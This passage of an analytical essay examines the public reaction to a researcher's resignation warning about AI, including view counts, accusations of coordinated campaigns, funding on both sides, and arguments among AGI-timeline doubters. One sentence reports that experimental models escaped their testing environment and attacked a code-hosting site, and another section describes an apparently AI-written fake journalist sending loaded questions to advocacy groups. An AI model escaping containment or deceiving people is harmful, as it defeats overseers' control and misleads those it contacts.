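On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed similar views. The day after his essay appeared, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo argues that Amodei and Coxon agreed only about the danger, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

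President Trump responded on 14 September with six posts on Truth Social, the network he owns. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes one in which he called the claim that "AI is going to take over the World" a hoax. In another, according to the AFP report *Truth Social posts* (RTL Today, 2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He called opponents of AI and data centres traitors, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

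Coxon had warned about systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources", and had not mentioned robots. A reader who knew the warning only from Trump's posts would have thought it much sillier than it was. In the same way, doubters' views seem sillier than they are when people report them as a belief that AI is useless.

#### Why this thread and not the earlier ones

Other researchers had resigned with much the same warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's thread with a post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma's announcement that he was resigning from Anthropic drew about 1 million views in two days.

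paddo thinks Coxon's thread spread because senior colleagues confirmed it. That probably helped, but in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed a letter asking the government to support ways of pacing AI development. They had far more seniority between them than the people who replied to Coxon, and their letter did not cause anything like the same uproar.

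Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. By the summer of 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near them, mainly because of concerns such as electricity prices, so many people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies. OpenAI had also reported that experimental models had escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts code. Lichtenberg's other explanation is close to luck. In what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start from an accident of timing, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

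paddo and Johnston call the episode a "preference cascade", which is a different process. In a preference cascade, people already hold a view privately and start to say it once others do. This fits Hubinger and his colleagues, who are unlikely to have learned about extinction risk from Coxon's thread. An availability cascade seems a better description of what may have happened among people who had never thought about it. The distinction affects how much weight to give the agreement. If people with relevant knowledge reveal what they privately believed, outsiders learn something. If people believe a claim because it is everywhere, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence for it.

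### What 173 million views means

| When | Reported views | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Morning of 9 September | 86 million | Harding |
| Afternoon of 10 September | Over 150 million | Forlini |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
| 25 September | 173 million | Johnston |

About half the views came by the first morning, and the last twelve days added only 4 million. By then people were mostly learning about Coxon from television, newspapers and each other.

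Journalists often report view counts as counts of people. Lichtenberg reports 100 million views of the thread, then refers to "over 100 million accounts on X". *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, February 2026) reports more than 55 million views of an essay on X about AI and jobs, but the caption under the essay author's photograph says that more than 50 million people had viewed it.

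X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so a person who sees it three times can add three views. If every view by the first morning had come from a different person, the thread would have reached as many people as more than two thirds of X's 125 million daily mobile users. It was certainly popular, but much of the total more likely came from repeated views.

A view also doesn't mean that someone read the post, let alone agreed with it. On 13 September, paddo counted 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts on the first post, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every thousand. Suppose the average viewer saw the post three times, half of those people read it, and one reader in twenty became more worried about AI. About 1.4 million people would then be more worried, which is a lot but less than 1 per cent of the number in the headlines.

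#### Did the public start to care more?

Johnston cites a post by David Shor, who runs Blue Rose Research, a firm that works with Democrats. The firm's polling suggested that the salience of AI had risen more in a week than in the previous year. The claim is plausible, but it is hard to interpret without the size of the two increases.

Earlier work by Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue over the past year but still ranked only 29th out of 39. In March, the firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th out of 40. The March ranking used maxdiff, a method in which people see a few issues at a time and choose the most and least important, so they can't call everything important. An issue that starts near 30th place can rise faster than it ever has and still matter less to voters than prices or health care.

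The technology policy think tank ITIF distrusts Blue Rose's work on AI. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF objects that the firm showed people a political advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years, then measured how far it moved them towards Democrats. This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of public opinion, but it matters less for a trend in salience, as long as the firm asks the same question each time.

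If salience did jump, the thread may not have been the only cause. In the same few days, share prices fell, the heads of three AI companies endorsed slowing down, and the president attacked the idea. People who think the danger is a hoax may also have started to rate AI as an important issue.

### Who was behind the backlash?

Parker Thayer, a researcher, argued on X that Coxon's thread was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), his evidence was that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction had promoted the thread in its first minutes, and that these people shared funders with one another and with the AI companies. Thayer pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who partly funds the Survival and Flourishing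 Fund. Both have invested in Anthropic. Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been under way for a long time, but a few days later he joined the call to slow down.

Someone had prepared for the announcement. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The simplest explanation is the one paddo gives, an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it.

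The news outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he was not working with any third party. It identified the firm as DEY., which represents prominent people in AI safety (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, a forum repost of the outlet's announcement). If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a good reason to be more careful with claims of his that nobody else can check. It would not affect Hubinger's statement about his own beliefs.

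#### Johnston's analysis

On 25 September Tyler Johnston made the reverse accusation, arguing that people close to the AI industry were driving the attacks on Coxon and other safety advocates. Johnston works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and is therefore on one side of this argument. The group also runs Model Republic, which published his analysis.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. The number of posts in each category jumped right after Coxon resigned.

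Many of the accounts had links to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups tied to the industry, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which pays for some of this political work. He also names the All-In podcast and the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". But he found that people with no known ties also posted heavily, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses the warnings as industry hype.

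The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part and that some of them posted a lot, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the backlash they caused. Johnston searched for accounts that were attacking safety advocates, so his sample does not show how most people on X reacted. Many people who write about AI a lot work for someone with a stake in it, so to show that industry ties were unusually common among the attackers, he would also need to know how common they are among people who post about AI policy but did not join in.

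The jump after 8 September does not show coordination either. Tens of millions of people had probably just seen the thread, and anyone who disliked its message had a reason to reply that week. Critics would also have repeated one another's arguments, because people on X read their allies' posts. A similar search for accounts that supported Coxon would presumably have found a jump on the same day, many shared phrases, and a good number of people who work for safety organisations.

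Thayer and Johnston each noticed that people who agree with each other and share funders posted at about the same time, and each took this as a sign of a campaign by the other side. Both sides may have done some organising, since political groups and public relations firms exist to do it, but these people would have posted at much the same time without it. Better evidence of coordination would be shared instructions, payments for particular posts, or several accounts using the same unusual wording before any could have copied it from another.

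### Money on both sides

Groups that fear losing control of AI have been interested in online creators for some time. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, hired John Sherman to lead its work with the public. CAIS announced that its campaign would include emotional video advertisements, new podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley held by the Frame Fellowship, a programme for creators. People who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips came to learn how to warn their audiences that AI could wipe out humanity.

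Creators who take this money can still be sincere. Someone who already worries about AI may accept a fellowship because it gives them time to make videos about it. But funding changes how often viewers hear a message, and someone who sees the same warning from a book reviewer and a climate activist may think they reached the same conclusion independently. If both attended the same event, the second video is much weaker evidence that the worry is widespread, but viewers can't take this into account unless the creators tell them about the event.

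Much of the industry's money goes into politics. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, reports that rival technology super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had spent heavily during the year. AI companies and their investors don't all want the same laws, and some of this money supports candidates who favour regulation.

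In February, Michael Chen, a journalist at a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed the campaign group PauseAI for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". In April he sent Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, loaded questions and the title of an article he had supposedly not written yet. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who concluded that AI had probably written both the email and almost everything on the site.

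According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen does not exist and the trail of ownership appears to lead to OpenAI. Plagiarism Today and PauseAI both rely on Johnston's investigation, so neither independently confirms it, and the apparent ownership trail does not show that anyone at OpenAI ordered the articles. A made-up reporter is still worse than an openly advertised fellowship, because the groups that Chen contacted did not know they were answering a machine, while people who watch a creator can at least ask who paid for the video.

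### Is the whole thing a corporate plot?

The broadest accusation is that AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, describes three versions of it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). One is that the warnings are advertising, since software that could kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. Another is that they are meant to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that the companies are seeking regulatory capture, as in LeCun's complaint about Anthropic's espionage report.

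Alexander's first reply is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also lists people who left the industry and kept warning about it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who put about $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Coxon had no financial reason to inflate Anthropic's value, because he left before any of his shares vested, as he told Axios according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

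The survey is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander doesn't compare it with a survey of company staff, and a list of famous people can't substitute for one. He also overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence. He says Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, shortly after explaining that Hinton had quit a job at Google to speak out.

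His second reply is that the executives were giving these warnings long before they had companies to promote. Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. This is the best argument of the three, because anyone who thinks Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude has to explain why he voiced them ten years before it existed.

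Alexander's third reply is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business plans. Trump unintentionally gave this some support in his posts of 14 September, when he asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Less than a year earlier, his adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. It is hard to see how the same rule could both enrich Anthropic and ruin it. Thayer's theory has a similar problem, since it would be odd for people who own shares in Anthropic to campaign to "regulate AI into oblivion".

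Most Americans did not seem to believe in a plot. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 per cent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

#### What is left of the charge

A sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million testing each new model, Anthropic could easily afford it, while a small competitor might have to close. Anthropic's executives could support that law because they fear extinction and still benefit from it. Judging whether a proposal amounts to regulatory capture requires looking at whom it binds and what it costs them, which Amodei's opinions in 2013 don't show.

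They also don't explain what he chooses to ask for now. paddo complains that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but proposed a response that lets Anthropic keep building and decide its own pace. Amodei may honestly think this is safer than leaving the work to less careful companies, as Coxon said many people at Anthropic do. But his proposal is also the one that suits the company best, so it deserves closer examination than one that would end Anthropic's business.

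Alexander's arguments also concern whether people mean what they say, not whether they are right. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away can accept all of his evidence, agree that Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon are sincerely afraid, and still think they are mistaken about how soon the danger will come. Doubters who rely on the plot theory therefore make their case weaker than it needs to be.

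## What do people who doubt that AGI is near believe, and how are they misread?

Most well-known doubters have better arguments than the claim of a corporate plot, and their arguments differ. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will absorb even very capable AI slowly. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think current methods lack something essential. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to automate all work eventually but doubts that clever software alone will make that happen quickly. Other critics think talk of AGI is mostly hype.

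People who doubt that AGI is near differ in how much danger they see in AI. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, while LeCun, who has similar doubts about language models, campaigns against restrictions on research.

| Doubter | When | How dangerous | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date for AGI, effects over decades | Serious but controllable | Make institutions more resilient |
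| LeCun | Perhaps a decade, using new methods | Dismisses extinction | Keep research and models open |
| Marcus | Bet against it by 2029 | Serious, even from unreliable systems | Create an agency to oversee AI |
| Erdil | Full automation around 2040 | Doesn't expect extinction within a few years | Plan now, but don't pause yet |
| Critics of hype | Often reject the question | Present harms and concentrated power | Govern the AI that exists |

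### What the doubters argue

#### Effects that spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they also called "normal". They objected to treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own, and expected it to change society greatly over several decades.

They argue that after a laboratory builds a better model, a company still has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and employers and governments have to change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits on the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a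 chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

However, they also report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a company can sometimes remove a barrier by redesigning its product. This is much harder for air traffic control, another of their examples, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

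Their boldest claim is that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They acknowledge that a reader can accept their economic argument but reject their safety argument, since the two barely overlap. They favor a policy of resilience, which means preparing institutions to respond to harms nobody predicted.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put this view on a chart with two scales: how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second. Kapoor and his colleagues score themselves high on both, so they don't fit well anywhere on a single line from sceptic to believer.

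#### A missing ingredient

LeCun objects to training models to predict the next piece of text, because he thinks text is a poor way to learn how the physical world behaves. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of the time were trained on. He wants systems that learn from video and plan by predicting the results of their actions, and he left Meta to build them.

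He expects human-level AI sooner than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take several years if not a decade, though possibly much longer, and pointed out that this was not far from Sam Altman's forecast.

In talks in 2023, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. If a model has a probability *e* of making a mistake at each word, its probability of writing *n* words without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, the model gets through 1,000 words without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, and through 10,000 words about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them.

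Marcus argues that neural networks, the technology behind language models, become unreliable when a problem differs from those in their training data. He wants to combine them with systems that use explicit rules. He is more worried than LeCun about the harm careless people could do with unreliable AI, and in May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to oversee AI. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included cooking competently in any kitchen and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

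Many researchers shared a weaker version of this view. According to Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), 76 per cent of 475 researchers in a March 2025 survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve AGI. Some of them may still have thought AGI was likely because they expected a new approach to arrive soon.

#### More than clever software

In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which involved not only more horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities at around the same time. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an AI-generated summary of another episode, Erdil's timeline was then 30 to 35 years or more.

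By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave this estimate in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. The two disagreed mainly over whether AI could, without more chips, speed up AI research enough to achieve perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent.

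Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan and should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at 20 per cent. That is alarming by most people's standards, and he is a doubter mainly by comparison with Kokotajlo.

#### Critics of the whole conversation

Some critics think people shouldn't be arguing about AGI dates at all. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace the argument to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes the debate. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on AI in education, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's more modest framing.

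Five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Bryson (2026) wrote in *AI will not "launch" again* that AI would not "launch" in the next six months. She was still deeply worried about the American election, war, the climate, and inequality so extreme that governments struggle to regulate corporations. She also praised "absolutely amazing" work in solar energy, medicine and water supply, and argued for redistribution.

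Doubters differ widely about how dangerous AI is, as the website Doom or Bloom shows. It orders public figures from doom to bloom. The technology critic Ed Zitron is fourth from the doom end, between Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, two prominent critics of AI hype, come soon after. Marcus is next to Dario Amodei, and LeCun is close to the bloom end. The site chose the order itself, so it is a rough guide to what these people think.

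### How ten years became bad news

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. Patel began the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, by asking why this would be the decade of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and not the year of agents.

Karpathy said that he used agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but that nobody could yet employ one like an intern because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade. When Patel asked why not one year or fifty, Karpathy said that he had watched 15 years of predictions, that the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me."

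The next day Karpathy posted a clarification on X, because many people had taken the interview as a blow to AI. Readers can compare Fortune's account of the reaction, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025), with the interview and with the clarification, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

| What Karpathy said | What Fortune reported |
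|---|---|
| Agents need about a decade | AGI is "at least" a decade away |
| "Slop", about AI-written code | "Slop", as a verdict on progress towards AGI |
| More pessimistic than San Francisco AI parties and X, but more optimistic than "AI deniers and skeptics" | More pessimistic than many public predictions |

The small change to "at least" turns a middle estimate into a minimum. Karpathy made the "slop" remark after describing how he built a small version of ChatGPT, about 8,000 lines of code. The coding models kept replacing a part he had written himself with the standard version found on the internet. He did think the industry was overselling such models, so Roytburg didn't invent the criticism. Her article also quotes him calling the models "amazing" and ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI", so anyone who read past the headline could correct the impression it gave.

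Miessler reports in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* that many people online took Karpathy's interview to mean that Marcus was right and that people expecting AGI within a few years had lost. The podcast host John Coogan joked that AI was fake and that people should invest in food, water, shelter and guns. He also noted, more seriously, that Karpathy's ten years was close to what Altman had written in September 2024, when he suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Altman's readers generally took this as a bold forecast, and it was if anything bolder than Karpathy's, since superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI.

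Karpathy described his timeline as five to ten times longer than those he heard at parties. Mowshowitz calculated that this puts AGI only one or two years away for the partygoers, so almost anyone sounds pessimistic by comparison.

### How people misread "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide because so many readers had misunderstood their essay. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge "strange" because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They had argued that AI's effects would come slowly even if it improved rapidly, so a disappointing model was not evidence for their view.

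They also deny that "normal" means mundane or predictable. They wrote that chatbot companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots helped some users develop, had surprised nearly everyone, and that nobody could say what AI's social effects would be in three to five years. They expect larger effects on jobs than most economists who study the subject do, and they think only people in Silicon Valley could consider them sceptics.

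They accept some of the blame. They say the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", but that this would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, understood them to expect gradual progress to something like AGI over the next few decades, with AI able to replace people in much of what they do. If that was right, the writer thought, "normal" was the wrong word. This attentive reader was still unsure what the view was, which suggests that the title was a poor choice.

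### Four recurring misreadings

People often take a late timeline to mean that there is no danger. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that expecting AGI in a decade now counted as the "anti hype" position, since a decade might not be enough time to prepare. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and someone who expects it in two can both think it is dangerous, even if they disagree about when to start preparing.

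A related mistake is to read "not soon" as "never". LeCun's estimate is "several years if not a decade", yet he is commonly described as thinking AGI is impossible. Some doubters do think that, and Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible depending on the definition, so readers have to check which claim a person is making.

Readers also mistake criticism of hype for a denial of progress. In one interview, Karpathy called the models amazing but complained about how companies sold them. In one post, Bryson rejected the idea of a launch but praised the technology.

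The last error is to treat the weakest doubter as representative of them all. In 2024 Mowshowitz cited Grady Booch's refusal of a vague bet as a "fun pure" example of a bad take, although Booch had given reasons elsewhere. In 2025 Coogan credited the programmer George Hotz with foresight for saying that GPT-12 would not be AGI. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-12 wasn't due until about 2039 at the pace of the time, so Hotz had predicted very little. People who want to make doubters look foolish can quote Hotz and ignore Erdil's arguments.

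Nobody has measured how common these errors are.

#### Criticism that survives a correct reading

A critic has misread a doubter if the objection doesn't apply to what the doubter actually said, but many objections do apply. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that they don't mean to understate AI's impact, and still disagrees with them. Mowshowitz understood Karpathy's prediction that AGI would blend into ordinary economic growth of about 2 per cent a year, but thought this was absurd for a technology that could do any economically valuable task as well as a person.

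theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, gets the argument partly wrong. The post reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to deny that, because they think law, habit and institutions would still slow AI's effects. But the post also asks why AI couldn't manage other AIs, which is a real problem for them. If new companies could run almost entirely on AI, they wouldn't have to wait for old ones to retrain their staff.

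Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had never selected people for perfect forecasting, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they meant what people can do with training and tools, not without them.

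The correction is fair, but it doesn't show that trained teams are near the limit, which was the claim Alexander doubted. Their definition also makes the prediction harder to refute, because better AI can improve the human side of the comparison too.

#### Doubters make the same mistakes

When Patel introduced Kokotajlo in November 2026, he said that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless AI companies slowed down substantially, not that everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years. Patel had spent months debating these questions and largely shared Kokotajlo's timeline by then, so opponents aren't the only ones who simplify what people worried about AI say.

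Farrell and Shalizi's history may well be right that science fiction shaped how people talk about superintelligence, but an idea's origin doesn't make it false. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, relies on recent measurements of AI research. Readers who know the people worried about AI only as fans of 1990s novels would be poorly prepared to answer their arguments.

### How the predictions have turned out

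Doubters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but so did most other people. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company heads were only a little too optimistic. Todd had an interest in this result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also lists his own forecasting errors.

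The clearest forecasting failures were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Marcus wrongly called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd, who was far more bullish than most, had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

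LeCun's formula failed as a prediction too. Patel reports that the AI worked on the Millennium problem for 88 hours, and a system that could never recover from a mistake would have had no chance. LeCun and Marcus could reply that the best systems now search, check their work and use other software, which is closer to what they recommended than the chatbots of 2023 were. That is partly fair, but these systems are still built around language models, and both men had expected a bigger move away from language models.

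Karpathy's complaint about coding also soon became outdated. By April 2026, AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours. Most forecasters had not expected this until the end of the year. His estimate that AGI was a decade away, in 2035, could still prove right.

#### Mixed results for "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. That looks wrong now. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still direct most of the work, so recursive self-improvement is not complete.

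The pair have since changed their emphasis. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that their framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern, and that people should take that possibility seriously. The 2025 guide had said that the limits on AI's effects would hold even if AI improved itself, and acknowledged only in a footnote that self-improvement would make the pair more likely to be wrong.

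Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have held up best on the economy. They said 2027 would look much like 2025, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. Most forecasters expected the same, so this is mainly evidence against people who predicted a sudden transformation. AI has spread somewhat faster than expected. Workers used it for 5.7 per cent of their tasks at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December.

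These results count against some doubters more than others. They refute the claim that language models couldn't do original mathematics, but not the claim that hospitals and courts would change slowly, which no laboratory result could settle. That makes the second claim safer but also harder to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want better measurements of how people actually use AI.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

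Patel had been a moderate doubter himself. In July 2025, according to the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 per cent. For about a year and a half he argued that models were less useful than they looked because they couldn't learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

On 13 November, Patel (2026) announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AGI by 2030. He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. AI's progress in mathematics had persuaded him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

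The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was little evidence AI could ask powerful new questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this but thought it mattered less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of solved puzzles has limited value to them. An AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe produces a better model, and it can try thousands of recipes and measure the results.

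He also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

Patel has kept much of his earlier view. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he has changed his mind about how long these weaknesses will last. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects the models that follow to be capable in all areas.

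Tadepalli (2026) identifies the gap in this kind of argument in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that is better than experts at everything, because companies would still have to collect data about work in other fields. METR studied research at one AI company, so its findings aren't evidence on that question. Tadepalli at first endorsed conclusions drawn from METR's report but later became less comfortable with them, so not everyone who looked closely moved in Patel's direction.

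Patel's forecast also needs a much larger speed-up than METR found. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so making that much progress in one year means going about six times as fast. Patel would answer that better AI researchers will speed things up further. That is plausible, but it is what he and Tadepalli disagree about.

Others were reconsidering too. Six days after Patel's essay, Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

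### A "long" timeline is shorter than it was

In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers' combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is earlier, and the decade Karpathy predicts ends earlier still. Both forecasts would have seemed rather early for AI researchers in 2023, but in 2025 and 2026 people treated them as cautious.

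Erdil's estimate fell from about 30 years to 14 in roughly a year and a half. These estimates are only loosely comparable, because AGI, full automation and outperforming people at every task are different milestones, but they have clearly become shorter. Coogan noticed the same change, writing that Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 had always sounded like the extreme edge of science fiction but now looked bearish.

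Timelines have also lengthened at times. After the disappointment over GPT-5, Mowshowitz thought that even the *AI 2027* team had moved their timelines to about 2029. By November 2026, Kokotajlo again thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

Someone who quotes a doubter therefore needs to give the date as well as the name. In 2023 a "long" timeline could easily mean the second half of the century, and a government that believed it could reasonably leave most of the preparation to its successors. A forecast of 2040 leaves much less time, since a child born in 2026 would still be at school then.

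Erdil has also made predictions that people can check much sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

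## Do people change their minds when they argue about AI risk?

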